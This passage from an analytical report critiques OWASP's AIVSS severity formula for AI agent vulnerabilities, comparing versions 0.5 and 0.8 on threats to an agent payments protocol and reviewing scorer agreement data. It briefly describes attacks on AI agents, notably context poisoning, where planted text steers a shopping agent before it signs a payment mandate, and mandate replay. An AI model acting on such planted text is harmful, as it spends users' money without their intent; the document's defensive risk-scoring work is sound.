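Version 0.5 used a different formula, which averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum:

AIVSS = (*B* + *F*) / 2 × *T*

OWASP averaged the CVSS score and the factor sum so that the flaw and the agent would count equally, which also kept the result between 0 and 10. But a severe flaw could get a low score if the agent was simple. In the supply chain example, an attacker takes over the host through a compromised software library. The CVSS score was 9.3, but the factor sum was only 1.0, so the result was 5.0. OWASP defended this result by arguing that the agent's capabilities did little to worsen the attack.

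In version 0.8, the same scenario has a factor sum of 6.5, up from 1.0, and a score of 9.7. Nine of the ten factors are essentially the same in both versions, and the tenth, which changed from goal-driven planning to Language, is 0 in both ratings. The increase therefore comes from the project's experts rating the same attack differently on those nine factors, which shows how much the ratings depend on interpretation. In this case, the new formula would have hidden the disagreement, because even a factor sum of 1.0 gives a score of 9.4.

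In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) used version 0.5 of the OWASP system to score threats to the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google designed to let AI shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The user authorizes the agent through a mandate, a signed record of what it may buy or pay. The signature protects the mandate from later changes, but an attacker can still manipulate what the agent reads before the mandate is signed.

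The researchers listed 48 threats and scored each one separately for each type of protocol deployment it affects. Eight threats reached the High band in at least one type of deployment, and the rest scored lower.

One of the threats is mandate replay, in which an attacker reuses a valid mandate, and its CVSS score is 8.9. With a single shopping agent the factor sum is 4.0, so version 0.5 gives (8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97 = 6.3. The rating drops from the top of the High band to Medium because the attack depends little on the agent's capabilities. If several agents can reuse the mandate at once, the Multi-agent factor rises to 1 and the score becomes 6.7.

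The last column of the next table shows the scores recalculated with version 0.8, using the researchers' inputs. The third case is context poisoning, in which planted text influences the agent before it prepares the mandate.

| Threat | CVSS v4.0 | Factor sum | AIVSS 0.5 | AIVSS 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate replay, one agent | 8.9 | 4.0 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| Mandate replay, several agents | 8.9 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |
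| Context poisoning | 8.3 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 9.4 |

The recalculation uses the old planning factor's rating for Language. For mandate replay, a different Language rating would change the version 0.8 scores by at most 0.1.

The new formula raises the score for mandate replay by 3.0 points, from Medium to Critical, with no new information about the flaw. It also removes most of the difference between the threats. Version 0.5 puts context poisoning in a higher band than replay, while version 0.8 scores all three cases within 0.1 of each other.

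Neither formula scores replay well. Reusing a payment authorization is serious whether or not an agent is involved, so lowering its score to 6.3 is hard to justify. But the agent adds little to the danger, so there is little reason to raise the rating from High to Critical. Anyone comparing AIVSS scores from different sources should check which version produced them.

### Agreement between scorers

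Aviv and colleagues also tested whether other people would reach the same severity bands as the one person who had produced the original scores. Eight participants from universities and industry each independently rated 15 of 25 threats. They filled in the CVSS v4.0 metrics and the ten factors, and the researchers calculated the scores.

| Measure of agreement | Result | 95% confidence interval |
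|---|---|---|
| Pairs of ratings in the same band | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |

The participants also matched the original band in 111 of 120 ratings. Gwet's AC2 and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement and count ratings in neighboring bands as partial agreement. For both, 1 means perfect agreement. Alpha is more sensitive to ratings that cluster in one band, which may be why it is lower and less certain here.

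This is encouraging, and it is better evidence than most scoring systems for agents have. However, it covers bands rather than individual ratings, so two participants could have disagreed about several factors and still reached scores in the same band. The researchers chose the deployment for each threat, which removed one source of disagreement. They also added rules to OWASP's rubric. For example, Non-determinism counts only if a model's decision helps the attack succeed, and Self-modification counts only if the agent can change its own code, prompt, settings or policy while running. OWASP's ratings for goal manipulation suggest that people would disagree more without such rules.

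The test also used version 0.5. Agreement on severity bands could be even higher under version 0.8, because its formula shrinks the differences between analysts' CVSS scores. With a factor sum of 7.5, two analysts whose CVSS scores differ by 1.8 points, as Microsoft's and the NVD's v3.1 scores do for EchoLeak, would end up only 0.5 apart. Higher agreement of this kind would not make the scores more useful for setting priorities, since a formula that rated every flaw Critical would also produce perfect agreement.

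### Whether the scores predict harm

There appears to be no published evidence that flaws with higher AIVSS scores cause more damage or attract more attacks. Aviv and colleagues built working demonstrations covering all eight of their High threats, on their own test system because no complete public deployment of the protocol existed. This work shows that the attacks are possible, but not that the High threats are worse than the 40 others, because the researchers did not run a comparable set of lower-scoring attacks and measure the damage from each.

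In December 2025, OWASP ran the closest thing to an outside check on the formula, a survey in which contributors to the project ranked the ten risks by severity. They put access control violations first, closely followed by unsafe interaction with critical systems and goal manipulation. The formula ranks these risks fourth, seventh and last, respectively.

The comparison is not entirely fair to the formula, because the contributors ranked broad categories while OWASP's examples each score one scenario. The goal manipulation scenario assumes only minor harm, and one where an attacker redirects an agent that controls payments would score much higher. The contributors' average rankings were also close together, so the exact order may not mean much. OWASP describes the survey as one data point for refining the system, not a replacement for the scores.

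Even so, the survey does not support the formula's ranking, and OWASP's document contains no other comparison with expert opinion. OWASP is also working with partners on a version of SSVC for agents, which would turn AIVSS severity bands into recommended actions.
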